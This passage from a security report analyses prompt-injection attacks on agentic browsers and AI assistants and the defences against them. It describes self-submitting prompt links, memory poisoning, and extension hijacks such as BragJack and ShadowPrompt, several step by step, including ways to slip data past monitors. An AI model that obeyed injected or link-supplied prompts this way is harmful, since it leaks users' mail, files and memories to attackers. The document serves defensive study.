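| Comet, GPT-5.4 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Atlas, GPT-5.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The researchers ran Comet and Atlas by hand, only three times per pair, so differences between individual sites are weak evidence for those browsers. The totals across all 50 pairs are more reliable. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet leaked it in 92 to 100 of 150, depending on which of three models it used.

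Comet had refused the Washington team's simple instruction a few months earlier. In SOPBench, the injected text resembled ordinary content on the page, and the private data was already in the conversation. Together, the two studies show that a refusal in one simple test is weak evidence that an assistant will resist a more careful attack. They used different tasks and perhaps different versions of Comet, so its defences did not necessarily get worse.

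For BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, the attack's success rate depended heavily on the destination. Data from a personnel portal reached Reddit in 3% of runs, while data from nine of the ten sources reached Google Forms every time. Forms usually collect personal details, so the attacker's request may look like part of the user's task. When the researchers used another model to refine the injected text over many attempts, the rate from the personnel portal to Reddit rose to 49%. On saved copies of real websites, the rates for BrowserOS ranged from 40% to 100% with hand-written injected text.

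Data could also cross between origins without an attacker. In one test, the sink page contained the source page in a frame, and the user asked BrowserOS to summarise everything on the page and write the summary into a text box on the same page. BrowserOS copied the private data every time. This result is partly due to the test's design, since the user asked for a summary of the whole page. But the user may not know that the frame belongs to another site, or that the site around it can read the text box. When the two pages were separate and neither contained injected text, the researchers saw no leaks.

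### SOPGuard

Wang and colleagues also built a defence, SOPGuard, and added it to BrowserOS. It keeps a record of where the assistant's information came from:

1. When the assistant reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with the page's origin as a label.
2. When the assistant produces something new from stored text, SOPGuard gives the result the labels of everything that went into it.
3. When the assistant is about to write on a page, SOPGuard compares the labels on the text with that page's origin.
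4. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses the action, names the two origins and asks the user to approve or deny it.

Suppose the assistant works out a user's average monthly spending from a bank statement. The average gets the bank's label even though it doesn't appear on the bank's page. If the assistant then tries to put the average into a Reddit comment, the user sees a warning.

SOPGuard uses the assistant's own model to determine which sites' data went into a new piece of text, which is the difficult step. Attaching the label of every site in the conversation would interrupt the user constantly, even for a comment that draws only on the page where it will appear. The researchers compared the model's labels with those of human annotators by dividing the number of labels the two sets shared by the number of distinct labels across both sets, so a score of 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-5.4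 and OpenAI's o3 scored at least 0.955 with data from two to ten origins, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored lower.

Part of the defence therefore depends on a model that has read the attacker's text. An attacker could try to mislead the model into attributing stolen data to the sink page. If this worked, SOPGuard would detect no conflict. When the researchers tested such attacks, the violation rate rose only slightly, even after many more attempts. They accept that stronger attacks may be possible.

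On the original benchmark, SOPGuard reduced violations in BrowserOS to zero. It slowed tasks by between 2.07% (from an average of 132 seconds to 135) and 5.79% (from 55 seconds to 58). It also requires extra model calls, which cost money. Task completion did not change significantly. For example, with GPT-5.4 on Mind2Web, a general browsing benchmark, the score was 32.8% without SOPGuard and 32.4% with it. BrowserOS scored only 16% to 53% on the three general benchmarks without SOPGuard, so the tests show that SOPGuard does little to reduce task completion in an assistant that already fails often.

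The zero result also depends on the definition of a violation. Wang and colleagues treat a transfer that the user approves as the user's own act, like copying and pasting. A person who clicks "approve" without reading would lose the protection, but the benchmark would still record no violation. The description of SOPGuard covers only tools that type or fill in text. Trail of Bits moved data out by having the assistant open a web address, so a complete defence would also need to check addresses.

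Detecting hostile pages was a poor substitute in the same study. None of the five detectors tested on the sink pages combined a low rate of missed attacks with a low rate of false alarms. BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of the contaminated pages, depending on the site, although Perplexity claims a 91% detection rate for it. WebSentinel missed almost none but flagged up to 44% of harmless pages.

### Four ways to limit access

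Developers can also use blunter restrictions than SOPGuard. The simplest is to give the model only the page's text, as Firefox does. The user must then do everything beyond reading, and the summary may be incomplete because it leaves out embedded frames. The University of Washington describes Firefox's assistant as the least risky and most limited of those tested.

Developers can also give the assistant a separate, logged-out session, as Trail of Bits proposes. This could be another browser instance or a small sandboxed engine. The assistant can still look up public information in that session, but it can't check an order or answer a message unless the user signs in again there.

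Each such login weakens the separation. For example, 9to5Mac reports that the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app supports password management and keeps its state between uses. After a few months, it could hold as many logged-in accounts as the user's Chrome profile. A logged-out session also doesn't protect private information the user has already typed into the chat.

Trail of Bits' next option is to replace general tools with one tool for each service, such as a dedicated Gmail tool, so that developers can restrict what each tool accepts. For instance, a tool that only searches mail can't open an attacker's website. However, a company may need dozens of these tools, and the assistant will be less useful on new or uncommon sites. The assistant can also still pass data between tools, such as from one that reads mail to one that posts messages.

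Finally, developers can let the assistant use general tools but limit the origins it may work with. Some companies do this with a list of sensitive sites. According to Roesner and Kohlbrenner, Anthropic blocks Claude's extension from certain categories of sites, such as banking. Chrome's agent asks the user before it opens sites on a similar list. A list is easy to enforce but protects only the sites on it, and a person's most sensitive information may be in an ordinary email account. A more general rule has to depend on what the assistant has already read.

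### Trail of Bits' rule for counting origins

Trail of Bits proposes that the host keep a list of the origins of all pages and attachments in the chat, counting every file as a separate origin. The number of origins on the list would determine which requests the assistant may make.

| Origins in the chat | Requests the assistant may make | Example that works | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
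| none | any | looking up a museum's opening hours | none |
| one | only to that origin | reading an article, then older articles on the same site | following the article's link to another site |
| two or more | none | comparing two attached contracts in the chat | emailing the comparison to a colleague |

The host applies the rule in the last row because it cannot determine which of several origins influenced the model. A hostile page could have caused any request in order to get data from another page, so the host refuses them all. The rule doesn't depend on interpreting the text or the user's task, so unlike SOPGuard, it would work even if an attacker controlled everything the model wrote.

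Lee and colleagues introduce agentic browsers with a task in which the user has a news article open in one tab and Gmail in another, and asks the assistant to email a summary of the article. Once the assistant has read the article, the chat has one origin, the newspaper's, so the assistant may contact only the newspaper and cannot send the email. If the user adds the Gmail tab to the chat, there are two origins and the assistant can make no requests. If the assistant starts with Gmail instead, it cannot load the article.

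The rule would block many of the tasks that companies advertise. An assistant could not collect ingredients from a recipe site and add them to a supermarket's online basket, or copy laptop specifications from several shops into a notes app. It also could not use an attached PDF to fill in an online form, because the file and the website are different origins. Users could still do these tasks by copying the text themselves.

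Web search needs special treatment because its results contain text from many sites, and an attacker can hide stolen data in a search query. Trail of Bits would allow a search only when the chat has no origin, and would then treat the results as coming from several origins. Read strictly, this rule would let the assistant report what it found but not open any of the results.

Some attacks would remain possible despite these restrictions. Trail of Bits notes that the attacker in the Instagram example could receive the data through Instagram's own chat. The rule would permit this because only one origin would be on the list. The rule also counts pages and files but not what the user types. If someone types a private detail into the assistant's chat and then asks about a hostile page, the assistant may send that detail to the page's origin. The host could prevent this by treating the user's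 messages as private data, but then even fewer tasks would work.

### Chrome's origin sets

Google's agent in Chrome has to work across several sites, and Parker's example of a normal task involves a recipe and a shopping basket. His December 2025 account describes a more permissive limit called Agent Origin Sets. For each task, Chrome is meant to keep two lists of sites. Read-only origins are sites whose content the model may receive. Read-writable origins are sites where the agent may also click and type.

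For the recipe task, the recipe site could be read-only and the supermarket's site both readable and writable. The agent could enter the ingredients on the supermarket's site, but it could not enter the user's delivery address into a form on the recipe site. Chrome would withhold content from every other origin, including an advertisement in a frame. Because the browser removes that text, the model cannot obey instructions in it or leak data from it.

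A separate component called a gating function decides whether an origin is relevant to the task. The planning model may propose a new site but cannot add it to the lists. Like the User Alignment Critic, the gating function is not exposed to untrusted web content. Before the agent opens a page on a new origin, a variant of the critic decides whether to allow it. The variant also checks any page that navigates to a new origin on its own. The agent can also use pages that the user has explicitly shared with it. Parker says Chrome divides other tools into those that read and those that write, and checks that each call suits the task.

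Google's first version of these limits tracked only the read-writable set, because the company wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tightening them. This may help explain why Gemini could read frames from other origins in the Washington tests a few weeks later, though Chrome might also have judged those frames relevant. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) repeated that Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to the immediate task, but it did not mention the separate read-only set.

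Chrome's design allows far more useful work than Trail of Bits' rule, but its guarantee is weaker because it depends on a judgment about relevance rather than only on a count. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that Google has not explained how Chrome makes this judgment or how well the judgment withstands malicious input. Keeping web text away from the gating function helps, but the planner that proposes the origins has read that text. An attacker who influences the planner could get it to propose a site that seems relevant but isn't.

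SOPGuard asks the user about each piece of text that crosses between origins. Once Chrome has approved the sites, its agent may move data from any readable site to any writable one without asking about the transfer itself, though it should still pause before making a purchase or sending a message. This saves the user many interruptions during a shopping task, but an attacker could use a hostile review on the supermarket's site to try to misuse whatever the agent has read elsewhere for the same task.

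### Labels smaller than an origin

All these limits treat a website as one unit. In October 2026, Zverev and colleagues argued that this is the wrong basis for protecting an assistant's user. They argued that restoring the same-origin policy is neither sufficient, because data can leak within one site, nor necessary, because many legitimate tasks have to move data between sites.

The proposed alternative, SPIDES, relies on labels for the individual parts of a page. The user lists the sites whose owners they trust, and those owners mark which text comes from strangers and which origins may receive each piece of private data. SPIDES replaces the strangers' text and the private data with placeholders before the model sees the page. On a shop's page, for example, the model would see the product's name and price, but not the customer reviews or the saved card number.

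The assistant can still use the hidden text by passing a placeholder to a second model that has no tools, and the answer comes back as another placeholder. It can also request the text itself, but SPIDES then restricts what it may do for the rest of the conversation. For example, once the assistant has read a stranger's review, it needs the user's approval before it clicks or submits anything on a trusted site. If no untrusted text has influenced the assistant, SPIDES lets it send private data to another site, on the grounds that the decision came from the user's request.

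Zverev and colleagues tested this on 28 linked imitation websites with 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which required data to cross between origins. Under their worst-case assumption about the model, 53.2% to 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model, and none succeeded against SPIDES. These figures are consistent with SOPGuard's earlier score of zero, because many of the new attacks stayed within one site or made the assistant take a harmful action without moving data, and SOPGuard was not designed to stop those.

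SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. It required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. When the researchers added enough approvals to SOPGuard to match SPIDES's protection, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard with up to eight approvals allowed. The tests assumed an ideal user who always recognises an unsafe request, so they probably overstate how well either system would protect a real person.

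SPIDES also decides which origins may receive data, so it may fail to distinguish a private message to a friend from a public post on the same social network. The paper describes a similar problem with the same-origin policy.

The larger obstacle is that website owners would have to add the labels and keep them correct as their pages change. Zverev and colleagues compare this with the accessibility information that many sites already provide for screen readers. That comparison is discouraging because Vardanyan complains of badly labelled controls. A missing SPIDES label would also be more serious than a missing accessibility label, which makes a button hard to find. Without the SPIDES label, a stranger's review on a trusted site would count as the owner's own text.

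## Handling links that carry a prompt

The limits described so far depend on the user's request being trustworthy. Chrome's User Alignment Critic compares each proposed action with the user's goal. SPIDES lets private data cross between sites when nothing except the user's request has influenced the assistant. Neither check helps if someone else wrote the request, which a prefilled prompt link makes easy to do.

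### Why assistants accept prompts in web addresses

A parameter is a named piece of text at the end of a web address. Search engines put the user's search words in one, so people can bookmark or share a search. Many AI assistants do the same with prompts. The data-security company Varonis explains in *Reprompt* (2026) that the parameter lets users and developers fill the input box as the page loads, which saves typing and helps with automation. Microsoft (2026) lists Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok among the assistants that accept prompts this way. A news site, for example, can offer a button that opens the reader's assistant with a prompt to summarise the article.

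A shared search link is mostly harmless because the search engine only shows results to the person who clicked, but an assistant may be able to act on the prompt in a link, for instance by reading that person's mail or opening another website.

Some products only put the link's prompt in the input box, where the user can see it, and send nothing to the model until the user presses Enter. Others submit the prompt as soon as the page loads. The word "prefilled" can refer to either behavior. Microsoft, for example, describes the links it studied both as filling in prompts and as running them when clicked.

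The behaviour of a single product can also be unclear. In January 2026, Varonis wrote that Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant, immediately ran a prompt carried in a link's URL parameter. In August, its paper *CoSnitch* (2026) said that the same parameter only put the prompt in the input box, and that Copilot ran it if the link also contained a second, undocumented parameter. Varonis doesn't explain the difference, but Microsoft may have changed how the first parameter works when it fixed the earlier flaw. A reviewer should test the current version rather than rely on either description.

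### How a click becomes a command

Someone who clicks a link normally agrees only to see a page. If the page automatically submits the prompt in the link, the click also gives the assistant a command that the user has not read. The assistant's website recognises the logged-in session, so the command runs with the user's usual access. The security company LayerX notes that another website could also silently redirect the browser to the link without a click.

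This is much like cross-site request forgery.

| | Cross-site request forgery | Prompt link that submits itself |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker prepares | a request to a website's server | a request to an assistant, in ordinary words |
| What gives the request authority | the user's cookie | the user's session, with any connected accounts and stored memory |
| What the receiving software wrongly assumes | the user meant to send the request | the user wrote the prompt |
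| What the attacker can cause | a particular action that the website offers | any combination of actions the assistant can take |
| Whether the attacker sees the result | usually not | yes, if the assistant can send data out |

Varonis found the third row's assumption in Copilot's connectors, which give the assistant access to other services such as Gmail. Copilot treated every use of a connector as a request from the user. Gmail correctly returned the messages, because the user had given Copilot permission to read them. The fault was in Copilot, which did not check whether the user had made this particular request.

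The usual defence against request forgery, an unpredictable token in the site's own pages, only partly works for assistants. An assistant could use the token to recognise prompts from its own buttons, run those automatically, and treat all others with more caution. But products accept prompts in URLs mainly so that other websites and people can write them, and those links would never have the token. Developers therefore still have to decide what prompts from outside links may do.

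### Five flaws in Comet, Copilot and Rovo

On August 27, 2025, LayerX reported a flaw in Perplexity's Comet that it named CometJacking. A single link could make the assistant search connected services such as Gmail and Google Calendar, as well as its memory of the user, and send the results to an outside server. Unlike Trail of Bits' attacks on Comet, which had needed a hostile web page, this one needed only the link's address. In its tests, LayerX copied messages from a connected mail account and collected calendar invitations. Perplexity normally kept stored personal data separate from routine tasks such as summarising a page, but the separation failed because Comet allowed a link to direct the assistant to its memory.

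Perplexity first replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable", an answer The Hacker News repeated in its article on the flaw. Perplexity later gave TIME a different answer, which Perrigo (2025) reported in *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity's Comet Could Make the Web Riskier*. A spokesperson said that LayerX had worded its report poorly and had not answered requests for clarification, and that Perplexity had then found the flaw independently and patched it before anyone exploited it. Perrigo's article appeared on October 7, so the fix came within about six weeks of LayerX's report. The companies disagree about who caused the confusion, but Perplexity's decision to patch the flaw is hard to reconcile with its first answer.

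Reprompt affected Copilot Personal. Varonis says it differed from EchoLeak, an earlier Copilot flaw, because it required no connectors and no prompt from the user. An attacker could ask Copilot where the user lived, which files they had opened that day or what holidays they had planned, and get a summary of their last conversation. The theft continued even if the user closed the Copilot tab.

After following the prompt in the link, Copilot took further instructions from the attacker's server, which could base each new question on the previous answer. Someone who inspected the link therefore could not have known what the attacker would take. Copilot's safeguard against sending out private data covered only the first web request.

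According to Windows Central (2026), Varonis reported Reprompt to Microsoft in August 2025, and Microsoft had patched it by January 13, 2026. Malwarebytes (2026) found no evidence of real attacks. Varonis said the flaw did not affect businesses using Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that works with a company's mail and documents.

That reassurance applied only to Reprompt. *SearchLeak*, published by Varonis on June 15, 2026, describes a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot's Enterprise Search. Enterprise Search accepted search terms in its URL, but the model also treated them as instructions. A link could make Copilot search everything the employee was allowed to see, including email, calendar entries, and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. Some of those emails might contain security codes for other accounts. Enterprise Search had fewer abilities than the ordinary Copilot chat and no direct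 access to the internet, but data still got out through another Microsoft service that the page was allowed to contact.

Microsoft had announced the fix on June 4 in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). It rated the flaw critical, said it knew of no exploitation, and told customers they did not need to do anything. But the flaw scored 6.5 on the industry's standard ten-point scale, because it could cause a serious loss of confidentiality but did not let an attacker change data or interrupt the service. Losing confidentiality may be the worst outcome for a company whose mail contains passwords or acquisition plans, so the critical rating is the better guide.

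Varonis found a comparable flaw in Rovo, an assistant from the business software company Atlassian, and described it in *RovoBlast* (2026). Rovo can search Atlassian's own project and document tools as well as connected services such as Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. One click was usually enough to make it retrieve and summarise sensitive company information. The attacker could send that information out through a built-in research agent, which could visit outside websites by itself.

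Varonis determined part of what Rovo could access by asking it to list its data sources. This is weak evidence alone because a model can describe its own access wrongly, but the researchers also retrieved company data in their tests. Atlassian had fixed the flaw by the time Varonis described it in August 2026. Varonis does not say when it reported RovoBlast or SearchLeak, so outsiders cannot tell how long either fix took.

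The most recent of the five, CoSnitch, affected Copilot Personal again. A link could reach the user's earlier chats, Copilot's memory, and any Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar or OneDrive account the user had connected. In one test Copilot retrieved the full text of an email that contained a password. As with Reprompt, closing the tab did not stop the task.

CoSnitch could also change what Copilot remembered. Varonis demonstrated this with a hostile web page that the user asked Copilot to summarise, and says a prompt in a link could do the same. A false memory would remain until the user found and deleted it. Changing the password would not help, because the memory was stored in the user's account and the attacker no longer needed access to the account. In one example, the researchers made Copilot tell the user that a known software vulnerability posed no risk.

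Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025 and says Microsoft shipped patches on August 18, 2026. Microsoft's advisory from that day describes the flaw as already fully mitigated, so at least part of the fix may have come earlier. The flaw scored 8.8, higher than SearchLeak, because Microsoft judged that it could also seriously affect data integrity and service availability. Microsoft reported no exploitation and again said customers did not need to act. It credited a Varonis researcher and two other people, one of them a Microsoft employee, which suggests that others also noticed the problem.

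Eight months is a long time to fix a flaw that one click could trigger, especially since Microsoft runs the service itself and doesn't have to wait for users to install an update. During that time Microsoft was also fixing Reprompt, which used the same entry point in the same product.

Perplexity and Microsoft reported no real attacks through the flaws in their products. Customers could not easily check this, because the stolen data left Copilot in requests that looked like its normal visits to web pages. Microsoft can see more in its server records than customers can, but Varonis says such thefts are hard to detect, which makes the lack of reported attacks less reassuring.

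### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Businesses have already used prompt links to try to influence what people's AI assistants remember. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The companies put most of these prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" or ordinary share links.

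A typical prompt contained a request for the summary the visitor expected, then an instruction for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Some also added passages of marketing text to the assistant's memory, including product features and selling points. Several prompts promoted health or financial websites, and one came from a security vendor.

Memory can extend the effect of a single click to later conversations. Many assistants store facts about the user, such as a preferred writing style or project details, and use them to personalise later answers. The model may treat an entry that came from a company's button as the user's own preference. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks a summary button on a blog and, weeks later, asks the assistant to compare cloud providers. The assistant strongly recommends the company behind the blog, and the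 finance chief has no reason to connect the recommendation with the earlier click.

Microsoft calls the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning and compares it to the manipulation of search results and to adware, software that displays unwanted advertising on a person's computer. Adware is the closer comparison because the entry stays in one person's account and affects only that person's answers. A user might willingly save a useful website as a source, but these buttons offered only a summary and hid the request to save the site in the link.

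The figures count attempts, so they are weak evidence of how many people received distorted advice. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the links or how many assistants saved the entries. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours previously reported in Copilot no longer worked. However, the researchers looked only at links in email, so they would have missed buttons that appeared only on websites.

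The practice will probably spread if it works at all. Free software tools let website owners add the buttons without special skill, and their makers advertise them as a way to get more citations from AI assistants. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that has learned to treat a whole site as authoritative may trust what strangers write in the site's comments or forums.

Users can undo the damage if they notice it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, has a settings page where they can read and delete saved memories or turn memory off. Most assistants have something similar, but people are unlikely to look there unless an answer has made them suspicious.

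### What a link should be allowed to do

The simplest remedy is to fill the input box and never submit the prompt automatically. This would have stopped all five flaws from working on a click alone. The user would have to press a key each time, which would break some automation. For instance, a bookmark could no longer produce a morning news summary by itself, and a workflow that opens such links would stop at the input box. Developers also need to look for forgotten ways that a link can submit a prompt. In CoSnitch, the documented parameter only filled the box, but an undocumented one bypassed that precaution.

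Filling in the prompt box without submitting it protects users much less against "Summarize with AI" buttons, because the visitor wants a summary and will probably press Enter without reading the prompt.

When a link supplies a prompt, the assistant should show the full prompt and where it came from. Rovo did not show a warning, ask for confirmation, or indicate in its chat that a link had supplied the text. The assistant may not know which website or email contained the link, so sometimes the most accurate label is "This prompt came from a link." The assistant should also show any settings in the link's address, since one assistant's panel took its permission setting from there.

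Showing the full prompt takes up space and slows people down, but an input box that shows only the first two lines would hide a request further down to save something in memory. Even when the whole prompt is visible, a person who uses these links ten times a day will soon stop reading it. The assistant could show a stronger warning only when a prompt mentions memory or private accounts. This would interrupt people less often but could miss a request in unusual wording. Displaying or checking the link's prompt also would not have exposed the most revealing questions in Reprompt, because they were never in the link.

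Starting the conversation without account access or memory is safer because this protection doesn't depend on the user's attention. In an agentic browser, the assistant would also have to start without the user's cookies, or it could still open the user's inbox as a web page.

How much users lose when a conversation opened from a link has no access to their accounts or saved memories depends on what they wanted to do. Someone who opens a link to summarise a public article loses almost nothing, since the assistant needs neither their mail nor their memories for that. It also doesn't need to save anything, so developers could block new memories in these conversations with little inconvenience. A link for replying to the latest email would be useless until the user turned on access to the account. Answers would also become less personal, because the assistant would no longer have access to the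 user's preferred language or writing style.

This remedy does not suit every product. Employees use Microsoft 365 Copilot's Enterprise Search to search private company data, so removing its access to that data would defeat its purpose. A product like this could instead treat the text in a link only as search words, as an ordinary search engine does, and let the model follow instructions only after the user submits them. Employees could still share searches, but opening a link would no longer immediately produce a written answer.

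An assistant should also apply its checks to every later step, since a prompt can start a long exchange. Reprompt got past Copilot's safeguard because Copilot did not apply it to later requests. Varonis suspects Microsoft limited the check to keep Copilot fast. More checks take more time and may block legitimate work, such as a research task that visits many websites. SOPGuard has only a small effect on speed, which suggests the delay can be small.

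The choice of check matters as much as how often it runs. In July 2025, shortly before Varonis reported Reprompt, Microsoft (2025) listed among its defences tools that detect injected text, requests for user consent and fixed rules that block known ways of stealing data. A detector may miss a prompt that arrives through the user's own input box. Rules that block known methods leave new ones open, as SearchLeak showed when it used a permitted Microsoft service.

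A stricter rule could be based on where the assistant sends data, regardless of how the request is worded, as in Trail of Bits' proposal for counting origins. If the host also counted connected accounts and stored memories as origins, an assistant following a prompt from a link could read the user's Gmail but could not send the messages to an attacker's server. The user would lose all the useful tasks that the rule already prevents.

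Developers could also make the assistant stop working when the user closes its tab. Closing the tab is a natural reaction to an unexpected page, but it did not stop Reprompt or CoSnitch. The drawback is that users could not leave a long task running after closing the page. An assistant could let tasks that the user typed continue and cancel only those that began with a link.

Companies that buy these products have fewer options. Atlassian's customers cannot remove Rovo completely, but Varonis advises them to disconnect services it doesn't need, block its access to legal, financial and personnel records, and turn off browsing agents they don't use. Ordinary phishing filters are little help because the links lead to the real websites of Microsoft or Atlassian. Microsoft has published searches that help security teams find links in email and Teams messages whose prompts contain words such as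 "remember" or "trusted". These searches should find many of the current marketing prompts, but a company that chose different words could avoid them.

For the mail and calendar panel described earlier, the developers could let a link fill the input box, but have the panel label the text and open it in a new conversation with no access to mail, calendar or memory. A user who wanted help with an email would then have to turn on mail access and press Enter. To make up for the extra steps, the panel could let users save their own prompts and run them with one click. These saved prompts could safely start with full access, as long as no website, extension or other program could add to the list.

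## Separating the side panel from other browser extensions

A list of saved prompts is hard to protect because browsers let extensions change web pages, and many AI side panels depend on web pages. An extension that can change the page inside the panel, or a page the panel takes commands from, can give the assistant a prompt without anyone clicking a link.

### Why attackers want the panel

The security company Forever Security divides AI browsers into a "brain", the model on the vendor's servers, and a "body", the software in the browser that can see the screen, open files and act on web pages. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026), the body accepts commands only from a particular page on the vendor's website, which for Comet is perplexity.ai. An attacker who controls that page doesn't need to break into the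 browser or the vendor's servers.

In Chrome, the trusted page is the ordinary Gemini web application, which gets its extra powers when the browser loads it in a frame inside the panel. This design probably lets Google update the application on its servers without releasing a new version of Chrome. But any code that gets into the frame also gets the panel's powers.

The panel is also a good place for phishing. Unit 42 showed that an attacker could display false content there. Many people have learned that a web page can be fake, but the panel sits outside the page, in the browser's own window, so a request for a password there would seem to come from Chrome. The usual advice to check the address bar would not help, because the bar shows only the address of the page in the tab.

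### The flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel

Browsers allow extensions to change the Gemini website in an ordinary tab. Users install ad blockers, translators and password managers to change websites in this way. Such an extension may be able to read a conversation with Gemini in the tab, which is a risk if its developer is dishonest, but it can't use the tab to switch on the camera, because the website itself can't do that.

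An extension that changes the Gemini panel gets much more access than the user agreed to, because the panel is part of the browser and no permission an extension can request covers control of the browser itself. Chrome therefore has to treat the Gemini web app differently in the panel than in an ordinary tab, which it did not do in late 2025.

The mistake involved declarativeNetRequest, a Chrome feature that lets extensions set rules for blocking or changing network traffic. Ad blockers use it to stop tracking requests. Chrome also applied these rules to the Gemini application's traffic inside the panel, so an extension with this basic permission could use them to inject its own JavaScript there. Google described the cause as "insufficient policy enforcement in WebView tag", according to TechRepublic's *Google Chrome Pushes Critical Security Update for 3B Users* (2026). Chrome already had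 the right policy but did not enforce it in the panel's WebView, a tag that embeds web content in a frame inside another page or program.

The public catalogue of software flaws lists this one as CVE-2026-0628. In Unit 42's demonstrations, an ordinary extension could do the following:

- start the camera and microphone without asking the user
- reach files and folders on the computer
- take screenshots of any tab showing a site that used an encrypted connection
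- replace the panel's content with a phishing page

After installing the extension, the user only had to open Gemini with the button at the top of the window. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10.

Sources disagree about when Google learned of the problem. TechRepublic says the researcher Gal Weizman reported it on November 23, 2025, while Unit 42 says it told Google on October 23. Google released the fix in Chrome 143 on January 5 or 6, 2026, either about six or about eleven weeks after the report. The details became public in March. Malwarebytes warned in *Chrome flaw let extensions hijack Gemini’s camera, mic, and file access* (2026) that AI browsers were stepping outside long-standing isolation boundaries, making both malicious extensions and phishing in trusted parts of the browser more dangerous.

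The fix came before Google introduced auto browse later in January. If Chrome had still had the flaw then, an extension might also have been able to make Gemini act in the user's accounts.

### BragJack

In September 2026, Forever Security published similar findings for four more products. Weizman, who now works there, had found that a single extension could take control of the assistants in Comet, Edge, Opera's agentic browser Neon and the Claude in Chrome extension. Forever Security named these findings and the earlier Chrome flaw BragJack.

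The extension needed two common permissions, declarativeNetRequest and one for changing web pages. It used them to put its own code into the page each assistant trusted, and the code then sent commands to the assistant as though the vendor had written them. The attacker's gains depended on the powers each vendor had given its page.

| Product | Access to the computer | Access to browser data | Control of the agent | Vendor's response |
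|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | files, camera, microphone | profile, screenshots | no | fixed in January 2026; $7,000 reward |
| Comet | files | profile, screenshots, browsing history | yes | $7,000 reward |
| Edge | none shown | none shown | yes | fixed in July 2026; $5,000 reward |
| Opera Neon | none shown | none shown | yes | $900 reward |
| Claude in Chrome | none shown | none shown | yes | $600 reward |

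The researchers considered Comet the worst case. Perplexity designed the whole browser around its agent, so a hijacked Comet could act on websites and read any file on the computer. Gemini probably has a "no" for control because Google had not yet released auto browse when Weizman reported the flaw.

Someone who controls a browser's agent can use the accounts the user is logged in to. According to Trent's *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (2026), one BragJack demonstration forced an agent to summarise the user's emails and send the summary out.

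Training a model to resist prompt injection gives little protection against this attack. An injected instruction normally arrives inside a web page or document, and a well-trained model may detect that it doesn't belong there. A BragJack extension instead supplied the entire prompt through the channel meant for the user, so there was no foreign text to detect. Weizman calls this prompt forcing. He explains in *ThisBash Escape* (2026) that the attacker can also read the model's replies and, if the model hesitates, send reassurance that seems to come from the user.

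Microsoft fixed the flaw in Edge on July 2, 2026, in version 150. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-55945, with a severity score of only 4.2. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome have no CVE number and rest on Forever Security's own account. Trent reports patches from Google and Microsoft, but says only that the other vendors paid rewards. A reward suggests that a vendor accepted the report, but does not show that it fixed the product. People who use the other three products should not assume that an update has protected them.

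The rewards are also a poor guide to severity, because each company sets its own. Microsoft paid more than eight times as much as Anthropic for a finding that Forever Security lists with the same capabilities.

The Hacker News describes all of BragJack as research demonstrations rather than attacks seen in the wild. Its article says at one point that the extension gained access with a single click, but Forever Security's table lists all five attacks as needing no clicks. For Chrome at least, the discrepancy may only be about whether opening the Gemini panel counts as a click.

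### ShadowPrompt

Google and Microsoft own their browsers and can change how extensions work in them. Anthropic can't do this for Claude in Chrome, which is an extension. Chrome stops other extensions from modifying Claude in Chrome, but lets the developer choose websites that may send it messages. Anthropic used this channel to connect the extension to its site, claude.ai. Two flaws in the channel show how hard it is to tell who sent a message.

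Koi, a company that monitors browser extensions for businesses, published the first of these flaws in March 2026 and named it ShadowPrompt. The Claude extension accepted messages from every subdomain of claude.ai. One type of message, which Anthropic had created for a demonstration to new users, contained a prompt that the extension passed to the model as if the user had written it.

One of the claude.ai subdomains ran code from Arkose Labs, which supplied Anthropic's CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from automated programs. An old version was still online and had a cross-site scripting flaw that the current version did not have. An attacker's web page could load the old version in an invisible frame, run a script there and send Claude a prompt.

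The user only had to visit the page. Koi demonstrated stealing a token that gave lasting access to a Google account, including its mail, files and contacts. Koi says an attacker could also have sent emails or copied the user's chat history. More than three million people had the extension.

This attack exploited missing checks in both the CAPTCHA and the extension. The CAPTCHA accepted messages from any website and displayed their text without filtering it, so the attacker could run a script on Anthropic's subdomain. The extension treated that subdomain like Anthropic's main site. The rule Anthropic's developers wrote therefore allowed the CAPTCHA to give their assistant orders, a possibility they may never have considered.

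Koi reported the problem on December 26, 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On January 15 Anthropic released a version that accepted messages only from the exact address of claude.ai, and Koi found that its attack no longer worked. Anthropic closed the report on January 27 but reopened it two days later, because people who had not updated the extension were still at risk from the old CAPTCHA. Koi told Arkose Labs about the flaw in its code on February 3, more than five weeks after telling Anthropic, and Arkose fixed it on February 19. Koi praised Anthropic's quick response, but telling both companies in December might have protected users of old versions sooner. Koi advises users to check that they have version 1.0.41 or later, though the next flaw affected much newer versions.

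### ClaudeBleed

Anthropic's January fix left the channel from claude.ai itself open. In April 2026, the security company LayerX found that another extension could use that channel. The flaw became known as ClaudeBleed.

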